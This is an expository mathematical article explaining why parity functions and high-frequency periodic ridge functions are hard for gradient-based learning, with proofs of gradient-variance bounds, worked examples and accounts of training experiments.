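# Parity and high-frequency functions as hard cases for gradient-based learning

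## What are parity functions, high-frequency functions and gradient-based learning?

A parity function takes one of two values, depending on whether a chosen subset of its input bits contains an even or odd number of ones. A high-frequency function is a wave that repeats many times over the range of its inputs. Both have short formulas, and small neural networks can compute them. But once the input is moderately long or the wave's frequency moderately high, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, typically needs so many steps to find those networks that training fails in practice.

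Learning theorists have treated parities as a hard case since the 1990s. Two later papers tied the difficulty directly to the gradients that train neural networks. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2018), studied periodic functions of real-valued inputs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied parities and also trained networks on them. More recently, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, argue that an explanation of why networks train well is inadequate if it applies to arbitrary targets, because networks can express parity perfectly but cannot learn it efficiently.

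### Parity functions

Let d be the number of input bits. In one common notation each bit is 0 or 1, and a second string v of d bits marks the positions that matter, with a 1 at every relevant position and a 0 elsewhere. The inner product v·x (multiply the two strings position by position and add up) then counts the ones at the relevant positions, and the parity function is

h(x) = (−1)^(v·x),

which equals +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this form. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, write +1 in place of the bit 0 and −1 in place of the bit 1. If S is the set of relevant positions, the parity is now simply the product of the bits in S, since each −1 flips the sign once. The table shows two of the parities on three bits. For the first of them, v is 101.

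| Bits as 0/1 | Bits as ±1 | Parity over positions 1 and 3 | Parity over all three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 001 | +1, +1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 010 | +1, −1, +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 011 | +1, −1, −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 100 | −1, +1, +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 101 | −1, +1, −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 110 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 111 | −1, −1, −1 | +1 | −1 |

Flipping any one relevant bit changes the label. If all inputs are equally likely, a predictor that ignores even one relevant bit therefore does no better than random guessing. For example, with three-bit inputs, the parity over positions 1 and 3 is +1 for two of the four inputs whose first bit is 0 and −1 for the other two. The same holds for the four inputs whose first bit is 1, so the first bit alone doesn't help predict the label.

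There are 2^d parities on d bits, one for each subset of the bits, including the constant +1 for the empty subset. Three bits, for example, have eight parities. The full parity is over all d bits. A sparse parity involves only k bits, with k much smaller than d. Theorists usually hold k constant while d grows, as *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) does. In experiments, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses 2 relevant bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 parities over exactly 3 bits and about 10^30 parities of all sizes.

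### Periodic ridge functions

With real-valued inputs the corresponding class consists of functions of the form

h(x) = ψ(w*·x),

where w* is a hidden vector of d weights and ψ is a function of a single number that repeats with period 1. The standard example is h(x) = cos(2π w*·x). Its value stays the same when x moves at right angles to w*, so over a plane its graph looks like a corrugated sheet. Hence the name periodic ridge function.

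The direction of w* sets the direction of the wave, and its length, ‖w*‖, sets the frequency. Moving x a distance t in the direction of w* changes w*·x by ‖w*‖t, so one period spans a distance of 1/‖w*‖. Whether this frequency is high depends on how widely the inputs spread. If the coordinates of x are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, then w*·x also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation ‖w*‖, however large d is. Shamir illustrates the problem with w* = (2, 2), whose length is about 2.8. The middle 95 per cent of inputs then cover about 11 periods.

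Parities belong to the same family. For a whole number m, (−1)^m equals cos(πm), so the parity (−1)^(v·x) is the cosine wave with w* = v/2, evaluated only at strings of zeros and ones. Each additional 1 among the relevant bits moves the wave half a period, from crest to trough or back, which is the fastest any wave can alternate on the whole numbers.

### Learning from gradients

The learning problem starts with a target function h chosen at random from a class. For example, the choice may be a random v among the 2^d possibilities, or a w* of fixed length in a random direction. The learning algorithm receives examples, each consisting of an input x and its label h(x), and has to produce a good predictor of h. The target is random because, as Shoshani and Shamir note, if it were fixed, an "algorithm" could ignore the data and return that one function.

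The predictor is a model p_w(x), such as a neural network, whose output depends smoothly on a list of adjustable weights w. A loss ℓ scores each prediction; the squared loss, for instance, is ½(p_w(x) − h(x))². Averaging the loss over the whole distribution of inputs gives the objective that training tries to make small:

F_h(w) = E_x[ℓ(p_w(x), h(x))],

where E_x stands for the average over x. The gradient of this objective, ∇F_h(w), lists its slope with respect to each weight. Because the average runs over the entire input distribution, theorists call it the population gradient. For the squared loss it works out as

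∇F_h(w) = E_x[(p_w(x) − h(x)) · ∂p_w(x)/∂w].

Each input thus contributes its prediction error, multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's output to each weight. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually random ones, and repeatedly moves a small step against the gradient:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇F_h(w(t)),

with η the step size.

Practitioners can't compute the population gradient exactly when the input distribution is unknown or d is large (100 bits already have 2^100 possible inputs), so they average the gradient over a batch of examples. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* uses batches of 32 in its parity runs. If every batch consists of fresh random examples, the batch gradient equals the population gradient on average, but differs from it by sampling noise that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Descent with batch gradients is called stochastic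 gradient descent. Sampling noise is different from the gradient variance that the hardness proofs rely on, which measures how much the population gradient changes from one target to another.

### Small networks can represent the targets

Neural networks can represent parity and high-frequency functions, so when training fails on them, the cause lies elsewhere. The usual building block of a network is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs [z]₊ = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of such units.

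A parity over S depends on the input only through m, the number of ones among the bits in S, so the network only needs to compute a function of m that alternates between +1 and −1. Shoshani and Shamir give an exact construction with |S| + 1 hidden units, where |S| is the number of bits in S. Unit j, for j from 0 to |S|, computes [2m + 1 − 2j]₊. The output weight is 1 for unit 0 and 4j(−1)^j for the others. When |S| = 3, the output weights are 1, −4, 8 and −12, which gives the following values.

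| Ones among the chosen bits | Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 − 12 + 8 = 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1 |

Each additional 1 among the chosen bits activates one more unit, which reverses the slope of the line. The weights also stay moderate, since the vector of all the weights has norm at most 6|S|^(3/2). For the full parity on 30 bits, this construction uses 31 hidden units and a weight vector with norm below 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a larger construction, with slightly more than 3d/2 units, in which each group of three units produces a bump at one even count and cancels at every other whole number.

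Waves are no harder to represent. Arora, Basu and colleagues proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that one hidden layer of at most p ReLU units can represent any continuous function of one variable that consists of p straight pieces. A triangle wave has two straight pieces per period. In Shamir's example of w* = (2, 2), w*·x is within three standard deviations of zero for 99.7 per cent of inputs. That range holds 17 periods, so 34 units are enough to cover it. The number of units grows with the frequency of the wave and does not depend on d. A cosine needs more pieces for a close fit, but 20 per period, or about 340 units in this example, reduce the error to roughly 0.01.

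### The data determine the targets

For parities, a simple calculation rules out the other ordinary reason for failure, a lack of data. If we write the label +1 as 0 and the label −1 as 1, the label is v·x modulo 2 (the remainder after division by 2), so every example gives a linear equation for the unknown bits of v. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes the standard algorithm, which solves these equations by Gaussian elimination, adding equations together to eliminate the unknowns one by one. This is especially easy modulo 2, because 1 + 1 = 0.

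Suppose the hidden string is v = 101, and the three examples are 110 with label −1, 011 with label −1 and 111 with label +1. They give

v₁ + v₂ = 1
v₂ + v₃ = 1
v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ = 1. The second equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1. The algorithm has now identified one parity out of eight from three examples, so it can compute the label of every unseen input.

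In general, about d examples are necessary and sufficient to identify v. They are necessary because v consists of d unknown bits and, as *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) observes, a label carries at most one bit of information about v. Exactly d random examples may not be enough, since some of the equations may follow from others. The d equations have a unique solution with probability at least 1/4, by a fact about random matrices that *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) uses. A few more examples make a unique solution very likely. A wrong candidate for v gives the right label on a random input half the time, so it fits N examples with probability 2^(−N). There are fewer than 2^d wrong candidates, so the chance that any of them fits d + 10 examples is below one in a thousand. For d = 30, 40 examples are therefore very likely to identify the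 correct parity among more than a billion.

Elimination also takes little computation, on the order of d³ elementary operations (27,000 for 30 bits), and needs memory proportional to d², as Raz (2016) notes in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*. It relies on correct labels, however, and learning parities from noisy labels is a different and much harder problem.

Shamir considers learning a target cosine wave with a model of the same form, cos(2π w·x), under Gaussian inputs and the squared loss. The objective is lowest only at w = w* and w = −w*, which both give the target function because the cosine is symmetric about zero.

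Gradient descent still fails to learn parities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on randomly chosen parities, using more than six times the width their construction requires. At around d = 30, the networks' accuracy had not risen above chance after any reasonable training time, even though a good network exists and a few dozen examples are enough to determine the parity.

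## Why does the gradient say almost nothing about which parity is the target?

In the training runs that failed at 30 bits, the network could represent the parity, and a few dozen examples were enough to identify it. The problem is probably the gradient, which is gradient descent's only source of information about the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at any given setting of the weights, the population gradient is nearly the same vector for almost every parity, so a learner that follows it takes almost the same step whichever of those parities labels the data.

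### Gradient variance

Fix the weights w, and let H be a finite class of possible targets, with |H| the number of functions in it. Each h in H has its own objective F_h, and so its own gradient at w. If h is a uniformly random member of H, the gradient is a random vector. The gradient variance is the mean squared distance between this vector and its average over the class:

Var(H, F, w) = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′[∇F_h′(w)]‖².

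Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues interpret this variance as the expected amount of "signal" about the target in the gradient. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, calls a gradient uninformative when the targets differ substantially but the variance is negligible, because the outcome of training is then probably independent of the target.

Gradient variance does not depend on batch size, unlike the sampling noise of stochastic gradient descent. It is also the information the learner needs, whereas sampling noise hides the direction of descent.

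### The bound for orthogonal targets

Two functions are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs, E_x[h(x)h′(x)] = 0. Under the squared loss, no multiple of one then predicts the other better than the constant zero does.

Suppose that the functions in H are mutually orthogonal and that each has a mean square E_x[h(x)²] of at most 1. Suppose also that the model's output is differentiable in its weights, and let G(w)² be an upper bound on E_x‖∂p_w(x)/∂w‖², the mean squared length of the derivative. G measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights, and it does not involve the target. The theorem states that, for the squared loss and for common classification losses,

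Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Deep Learning*, a longer version of the same paper, prove this by isolating the part of the gradient that depends on the target. Write g(x) for the derivative ∂p_w(x)/∂w, and g_j(x) for its entry for the j-th weight. The gradient of the squared loss is then

∇F_h(w) = E_x[p_w(x) g(x)] − E_x[h(x) g(x)].

Only the term E_x[h(x) g(x)] depends on the target h. Its j-th entry is the correlation between h and the model's derivative with respect to weight j. The other term, which we call a, is the same for every h.

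The average of a random vector is the fixed point with the smallest mean squared distance from it. Measuring distances from a instead of the average can therefore only increase the result:

Var(H, F, w) ≤ E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − a‖² = E_h ‖E_x[h(x) g(x)]‖² = Σ_j (1/|H|) Σ_h (E_x[h(x) g_j(x)])².

It remains to limit the sum of squared correlations for a single derivative g_j. Bessel's inequality does this. Take any function f with a finite mean square, and let c_h = E_x[h(x) f(x)] be its correlation with h. Subtract c_h h from f for every h in the class. The mean square of what is left cannot be negative, and when we expand it, the products of different targets vanish because the targets are orthogonal:

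0 ≤ E_x[(f − Σ_h c_h h)²] = E_x[f²] − 2 Σ_h c_h² + Σ_h c_h² E_x[h²] ≤ E_x[f²] − Σ_h c_h².

So the squared correlations of f with all the targets add up to at most its mean square. Applying this to each g_j and adding over the weights gives

Var(H, F, w) ≤ (1/|H|) Σ_j E_x[g_j(x)²] = (1/|H|) E_x‖g(x)‖² ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

Each derivative's squared correlations with the targets in the class add up to a fixed total, so it can correlate weakly with many targets or strongly with a few, but not strongly with most of a large class.

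The gradient can be large even when its variance is small. The shared term a is the gradient of ½E_x[p_w(x)²], the objective for a target equal to zero everywhere. With the squared loss, nearly all of the gradient therefore moves the network's outputs towards zero, which is the best prediction for a learner that has no idea whether a label is +1 or −1.

### Classification losses

The parity experiments used a classification loss, for which the split requires one more step. The loss has the form r(h(x) p_w(x)), where h takes only the values +1 and −1, so the product is positive when the prediction has the right sign. The theorem requires the slope of r to lie between −1 and 1. The hinge loss, r(z) = max(0, 1 − z), meets this condition, and its single corner does not affect the argument.

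By the chain rule, the gradient on one input is h r′(hp) g, where p is the model's output. This equals r′(p) g if h = 1 and −r′(−p) g if h = −1. A single formula covers both cases:

h r′(hp) g = ½[r′(p) − r′(−p)] g + h · ½[r′(p) + r′(−p)] g.

The target now appears only as a factor h in front of a vector that does not depend on it. That vector is g multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so its mean squared length is still at most G², and the rest of the proof goes through unchanged. (The printed proof omits the factor h that the chain rule produces, which swaps the plus and minus signs inside the brackets. The bound is the same either way.)

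With the hinge loss, the shared term can disappear. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) point out in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* that the hinge loss is 1 − hp as long as the outputs stay between −1 and 1. The entire gradient is then −E_x[h(x) g(x)], which is close to zero for most targets in a large orthogonal class, so the network starts on a plateau.

A plateau differs from a bad local minimum, where every small step increases the loss. Shamir notes that the objective for a periodic target may have no spurious minima and still be flat almost everywhere except close to the solution. Furman and colleagues give another example with tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of maps that are linear in each argument. They prove that, for every target such a network can represent, any local minimum with the smallest possible weight norm is a global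 one. But for parity on d bits, they also find a saddle point, a level spot from which some path leads down, near the half-learned solution. Its order is at least d/2, so moving a small distance t away lowers the loss by at most roughly t^(d/2). For 30 bits and t = 0.1, that is about 10^−15, up to a constant factor. A saddle this flat is hard to distinguish from a plateau in practice, so the result is easier to reconcile with the view of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that saddle points do not cause the failure.

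### Parities are orthogonal

To apply the theorem to parities, we need to show that any two different ones are orthogonal when the inputs are uniform. Let v and v′ be the strings that mark their relevant bits. The product of the two parities is (−1)^((v+v′)·x). The bits of x are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages over single bits:

E_x[(−1)^(v·x) (−1)^(v′·x)] = ∏_i E[(−1)^(x_i(v_i+v′_i))] = ∏_i ½(1 + (−1)^(v_i+v′_i)).

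Each factor is 1 where v and v′ agree and 0 where they differ, so the whole average is zero if they differ in even one position. For example, if bits are written as ±1, multiplying the parity over positions 1 and 3 by the parity over positions 1, 2 and 3 leaves only the bit at position 2, because the other bits are squared and become 1. The bit at position 2 is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so the product averages to zero.

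All 2^d parities therefore form an orthogonal class, each with mean square 1, and the theorem gives

Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / 2^d.

This bound is nearly tight. There are as many parities as inputs, so the parities form a complete set of perpendicular directions in the space of functions on d bits, and Bessel's inequality becomes an equality. For the squared loss, the variance is exactly E_x‖g(x)‖²/2^d − ‖g(0)‖²/4^d, where g(0) is the derivative at the all-zeros input, on which every parity equals +1. A better proof therefore could not lower the bound much, and a different network could exceed it only with a larger derivative.

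We can also explain the 2^d by looking at the labels instead of the targets. Takhanov bases a more general bound on pairwise independence, the property that a random target's labels on two different inputs behave like independent draws. Random parities have this property on any two different nonzero inputs. The vector E_x[h(x) g(x)] is an average of 2^d vectors g(x), each multiplied by a label, and under a random parity these labels are uncorrelated coin flips. The terms therefore mostly cancel, and their average is typically only about 1/√(2^d) times as long as a single term. Takhanov's general bound on the variance shrinks more slowly, like 2^(−d/2) for uniform bits, but it covers many classes that are not exactly orthogonal.

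### A two-bit example

The model p_w(x) = w x₁x₂ has a single weight w and takes two bits written as 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to w is x₁x₂, which is 1 only at the input (1,1). The table lists this derivative alongside the four parities, and the bottom row gives the average of the derivative times each parity.

| Input | x₁x₂ | v = 00 | v = 10 | v = 01 | v = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
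| 00 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation with x₁x₂ | | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |

All four correlations have absolute value 1/4. Their squares average 1/16 and add up to 1/4, the mean square of x₁x₂. Under the squared loss, the gradient is (w − 1)/4 if the target is the constant or the parity of both bits, and (w + 1)/4 if the target is a single-bit parity. The gradient's variance over the four targets is 1/16, which equals G²/|H| with G² = 1/4 and |H| = 4.

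Suppose instead that the model is w(−1)^(x₁+x₂), a multiple of the parity over both bits. Its derivative with respect to w has correlation 1 with that parity and 0 with the other three. The gradient identifies the target if the model contains the right parity, and otherwise it only rules out that one candidate. Learning this way amounts to guessing, which often works with the four candidates here but is impractical with 30 bits, where there are more than a billion.

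### How small the signal is

The square root of the variance gives the typical distance between the gradient for a random parity and the average gradient. The table shows the theorem's upper bound on this typical distance.

| Bits (d) | Number of parities | Typical deviation of the gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | G/5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | G/32 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | G/32,768 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | G/10^15 |

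For ordinary networks G is too small to make up for this. Consider a network with 30 inputs and 300 hidden ReLU units, whose random initial weights have variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, a common choice. The squared derivatives add up to about 170 on average, mostly from derivatives with respect to the output weights, so G is about 13. The typical deviation is at most 13/32,768, or 0.0004. Doubling the width roughly doubles G², which raises this bound by a factor of about √2, but adding one input bit roughly cancels that increase.

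By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a randomly chosen target parity has a gradient further than t from the average is at most Var/t². With 100 bits and a generous G of 1,000, fewer than one parity in a million has a gradient more than 10^−9 from the average.

The same reasoning applies to smaller sets of parities, since any subset of an orthogonal class is orthogonal. The 161,700 parities over 3 of 100 bits allow a typical deviation of up to G/402, a far stronger signal than G/10^15.

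### The experiment with random parities

In the experiment that failed at around 30 bits, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew the inputs uniformly at random and chose the string v the same way, so about half of the bits were relevant. They trained the networks with the hinge loss for up to 50,000 iterations and plotted accuracy for 5, 10 and 30 bits. The 30-bit network had about 9,600 weights. Accuracy after a given number of iterations fell as the number of bits grew.

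The theorem predicts this order of difficulty, but it does not by itself explain why training broke down at about 30 bits. A deviation of G/32,768 is small, but 32-bit arithmetic, with a relative precision of about one part in ten million, can still represent it, so sampling noise is a more likely cause than rounding error. For a target with values ±1, the term h(x) g(x) has the same length as g(x) on every example, so its average over a batch of B examples fluctuates by about 1/√B of that length. For a batch of 1,000, this fluctuation is about a thousand times the signal at 30 bits, and the two become comparable only at a batch size of about 2^30.

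Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, report a similar failure with a fixed set of training data. Each input was an image of a 13 × 13 grid whose squares were each black with probability 1/2, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares, a full parity on 169 bits. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 such images for up to 80 passes through the data. The network learned to label the training images correctly, but on new images it did no better than guessing. The training set was large enough to find the parity, since Gaussian elimination would almost certainly need fewer than 200 of those images.

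### What the theorem covers and what it leaves open

Neither experiment could rule out that some other network would do better. The theorem largely rules this out, because it assumes only that the model's derivative exists and has a limited size. It applies to networks of any depth and to any weights chosen without knowledge of the target, including a random or carefully designed initialisation. It does not directly cover later weights, which may depend on the target through earlier steps. Extending it to a whole training run, and then to a minimum number of iterations, requires a further argument, closely related to earlier results on learners that see only approximate averages of the data (statistical query algorithms).

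The theorem allows exceptions when G is large. One example is a model that computes all 2^d parities in advance and gives each its own adjustable weight. The derivative of its output with respect to each weight is a parity, which has mean square 1, so G² = 2^d and the theorem only limits the variance to 1. With squared loss and zero initial weights, the gradient is nonzero only at the target's weight, and one step of size 1 solves the problem. For 100 bits, this is infeasible because the model would need about 10^30 weights. But if the target involves only a fixed number k of bits, the model needs only the parities of that size, and Abbe and Sandon observe that gradient descent can learn the target from a layer that contains them all. For 3 of 100 bits, that layer has 161,700 units. Takhanov notes more generally that bounds of this kind multiply a tiny number by a measure of the model's regularity,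 so they may not cover irregular models that can still learn.

The orthogonality proof also assumed fair, independent input bits. If the bits are biased, some pairs of parities are correlated. Even with uniform inputs, parities are only nearly orthogonal on a finite training set, because their products rarely average to exactly zero. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) adapts the variance argument to that case.

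The theorem is also not useful for a target known in advance. A class with one member has zero gradient variance, but there is no unknown target to identify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn the full parity, but this does not show whether an ordinary network with random initial weights can.

The theorem concerns gradients averaged over all inputs, and Abbe and Sandon stress that it does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. On a single example, the gradient of the squared loss is (p − 1)g if the label is +1 and (p + 1)g if it is −1. Anyone who knows the input and the weights can recover the label from this vector, provided that g is not zero, and about d labelled examples determine the parity. Averaging over all inputs cancels this information. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic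 gradient descent with small enough batches can use it to learn parities in polynomial time, from a specially constructed initialisation that does not depend on the target.

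## Why are high-frequency functions hard even on smooth inputs?

The inputs to a parity are the corners of a cube, and flipping one bit can reverse the label. Neural networks usually receive real numbers instead, but Shamir proved that a periodic ridge function of high frequency is hard for gradient descent even when the inputs are smoothly distributed, for example along a bell curve. The gradient is nearly the same whichever direction the wave runs in, so it gives little information about that direction. Counting orthogonal targets is not enough to prove this, because the possible directions form a continuum and waves in neighbouring directions are correlated.

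### Fitting one cosine to another

In Shamir's example of fitting cos(2π w·x) to the target cos(2π w*·x), the learner only has to find the d numbers in w*. The inputs are standard Gaussian (independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the loss is the squared error, here without the factor ½:

F(w) = E_x[(cos(2π w·x) − cos(2π w*·x))²].

Two facts turn this into an explicit formula. One is the identity 2 cos a cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b). The other is the average of a cosine wave over Gaussian inputs,

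E_x[cos(2π u·x)] = exp(−2π²‖u‖²),

which is tiny once the wave completes a period or more over the bulk of the inputs, because crests and troughs cancel. Expanding the square and averaging each term gives

F(w) = 1 + ½exp(−8π²‖w‖²) + ½exp(−8π²‖w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − exp(−2π²‖w + w*‖²).

The two terms with a factor ½ depend only on the length of w or the length of w*. Only the last two terms depend on the direction of w*. They create two pits of depth 1, one at w* and the other at −w*. Differentiating the first of these terms shows that, at distance s from w*, its pit slopes down towards w* at a rate of 4π²s·exp(−2π²s²).

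| Distance from w* | Slope towards w* |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 × 10^−7 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^−33 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^−76 |

The gradient's pull toward w* is strongest when w is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, away from it. Beyond a distance of 2.4, the pull is smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. At an input x, the model's wave and the target's wave differ in phase by (w − w*)·x periods. They match on most inputs only if this difference is a small fraction of a period, which requires ‖w − w*‖ to be well below 1. Once the difference reaches about a whole period, the waves agree about as often as they disagree, and a small change in w has almost no effect on how often they agree.

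The width of the pit in the loss doesn't depend on the frequency or the number of inputs. Training usually starts near the origin. A higher frequency moves the pit further from the origin, and more inputs add directions in which it might lie.

### The landscape for w* = (2, 2)

Shamir plots the loss for two inputs and w* = (2, 2). The loss has a global maximum of about 1.5 at the origin and global minima of 0 at w* and −w*. Everywhere else it is almost flat, at a value of about 1. In the square where both weights lie between −4 and 4, the loss is within 0.01 of 1 over more than 97 per cent of the area.

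He counts these three as the only critical points, where the gradient is zero. The formula has two more, at right angles to w* and ‖w*‖/√3, or about 1.6, from the origin. They make no practical difference, because the loss there is less than 10^−90 below the plain. Both are saddle points, so gradient descent has no bad local minimum to get stuck in.

Gradient descent would still take far too long. The step size has to stay below about 0.05, or the weights overshoot the minimum. At that step size, the gradient alone would take more than 10^31 steps to bring the weights in from a distance of 2.

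With two inputs, the learner can succeed by guessing. If it knows the length of w* and picks a direction at random, it lands within 0.5 of w* or −w* about one time in nine, and descent from there is quick. With 30 inputs and the same length, the chance is about 2 in 10^23, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. A common initialisation draws each weight with variance 1/d, which makes ‖w‖ about 1, so the weights start about 3 away from w*. The pull of w* there is about 10^−75. The maximum at the origin pushes the weights outwards with a slope of 4 × 10^−33, which is far stronger but carries no information about the direction of w*.

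Some optimisers deal with flat regions by rescaling every gradient to a fixed length. Shamir points out that the scaling factor would be enormous here, so the method would need unrealistically precise gradients. Rescaling would amplify any error as much as the signal, so an error larger than the signal would stay larger.

Estimating the gradient from examples introduces errors of this kind. The slope of the loss on a single example, in the direction of w*, is typically about 8. Averaging over a million examples reduces the noise to about 0.008, and it would take more than 10^15 examples to reduce it to the size of the pull at distance 1. The training loss on a finite dataset is therefore nearly flat, with small random bumps that reflect the particular examples rather than the target.

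### The theorem for periodic functions in general

Another derivation of the cosine landscape applies to any periodic target and any model. Let φ be the square root of the input density, and let φ̂ be the Fourier transform of φ. Then φ̂(ξ) measures how much of the wave with frequency vector ξ is in φ. For standard Gaussian inputs, φ̂² is a bell curve centered at the origin, with standard deviation 1/(4π), or about 0.08, in each coordinate.

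Multiplying φ by cos(2π w*·x) replaces this bump with two half-size copies, one centred at w* and one at −w*. Multiplying φ by the model's cosine instead puts the copies at w and −w. The Fourier transform preserves squared distances between functions, so the loss equals the squared distance between the two pairs of bumps. While the pairs do not overlap, the loss is the sum of their energies, which stays constant as w moves.

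Shamir's general condition on the inputs requires φ̂ to be a localised bump of this sort. A density φ² is ε(r) Fourier-concentrated if the part of φ̂ at distance r or more from the origin has norm at most ε(r)‖φ̂‖. For a Gaussian, ε(r) eventually falls like exp(−cλr²), where λ is the variance of the inputs in their narrowest direction and c is a constant. In general, ε(r) shrinks quickly for smooth densities, because sharp edges require high frequencies.

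The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The target is h(x) = ψ(w*·x), where ψ has period 1, takes values between −1 and 1 and has bounded variation, meaning that its total rise and fall over one period is finite. Cosines, triangle waves and square waves all qualify.
- The input density is a mixture, possibly infinite, of ε(r) Fourier-concentrated densities. The inputs may thus form many clusters.
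- G(w)² bounds the model's derivative in the same way as for parities. (Shamir writes G for this squared quantity.)

If w* has length 2r and a uniformly random direction, and d exceeds some constant, then for the squared loss

Var(∇F_w*(w)) ≤ C·G(w)²·(exp(−c·d) + ε(r) + ε(2r) + ε(3r) + …),

where C and c are positive constants that do not depend on the model, the target or the inputs. For mixtures of Gaussians, Shamir summarises the bound as exp(−Ω(min(d, r²))), where Ω stands for "at least a constant multiple of". As with parities, the model can be a network of any depth or width. A further theorem, which Shamir derives from this one, turns the small variance into a minimum number of iterations.

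### How the proof works

As in the proof for parities, the gradient depends on the target h only through the correlations E_x[h(x) g_j(x)], where g_j is the derivative of the model's output with respect to its j-th weight. Each correlation is the integral of φh times φg_j. The Fourier transform preserves such integrals, so the correlation equals the overlap between the transforms of φh and φg_j, and only the transform of φh depends on the target.

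A periodic function is a sum of pure waves, ψ(t) = Σ_z a_z exp(2πizt), where z runs over the whole numbers and the squared sizes of the coefficients a_z add up to at most 1. Multiplying φ by a pure wave shifts its transform, so the transform of φh is

Σ_z a_z φ̂(ξ − z w*),

a row of copies of the bump φ̂ centred at whole multiples of w*. A cosine has only the copies at w* and −w*. A square wave has a copy at every odd multiple, with 81 per cent of the energy at ±w* and another 9 per cent at ±3w*. The copy at the origin, where z = 0, is the same for every w*, so it contributes only to the part of the gradient that all the targets share.

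Now draw a ball of radius r around every multiple of w* except the origin. Because the inputs are Fourier-concentrated, nearly all of each copy lies inside its own ball. Take another possible target w′, also of length 2r, whose angle with w* is between 60 and 120 degrees. For any nonzero whole numbers z₁ and z₂,

‖z₁w* − z₂w′‖² > 4r²(z₁² + z₂² − |z₁z₂|) ≥ 4r².

The centres are therefore more than 2r apart, and no ball of w* overlaps any ball of w′.

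A d-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions whose pairwise angles all fall in this range. To find them, we can choose vectors whose coordinates are random signs and scale them to length 2r. Two such vectors make an angle outside the range with probability at most 2exp(−d/8), so some set of about exp(d/16) of them has every pairwise angle within it. The balls belonging to each of these N directions form a region of frequency space, and these regions are disjoint.

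The total energy of φg_j is fixed and split among the regions, so on average a region contains at most 1/N of it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared overlap between φg_j and a target within the target's region is at most a constant times the energy of φg_j there. The average squared overlap is therefore at most a constant times 1/N of the total energy. Bessel's inequality gave the corresponding bound for parities.

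The parts of the copies that lie outside their balls contribute at most a constant times ε(r) + ε(2r) + …, since copies n places apart in the row have centres 2nr apart and overlap by at most 2ε(nr). Shamir then rotates the whole set of N chosen directions at random, so that each direction is uniformly random. The bound holds for every rotation, so it holds for the average. Summing over the weights gives the theorem for a single Fourier-concentrated density, with C = 10. For a mixture, the gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the separate clusters, so its variance is at most the weighted average of their variances.

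### What the two terms mean

The term exp(−c·d) reflects how many clearly different directions there are, so raising the frequency does not reduce it. With two inputs the term is not small, so the theorem gives no useful bound for w* = (2, 2), although the cosine landscape there is already flat. The explicit constant also makes the bound weak at moderate sizes. At d = 100, exp(d/16) is only about 500, while there are 10^30 parities, but it reaches about 10^27 at d = 1,000. With a single input there are no directions to choose from, so only the frequency can be unknown. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023) gives lower bounds for that case that grow as a small power of the frequency range.

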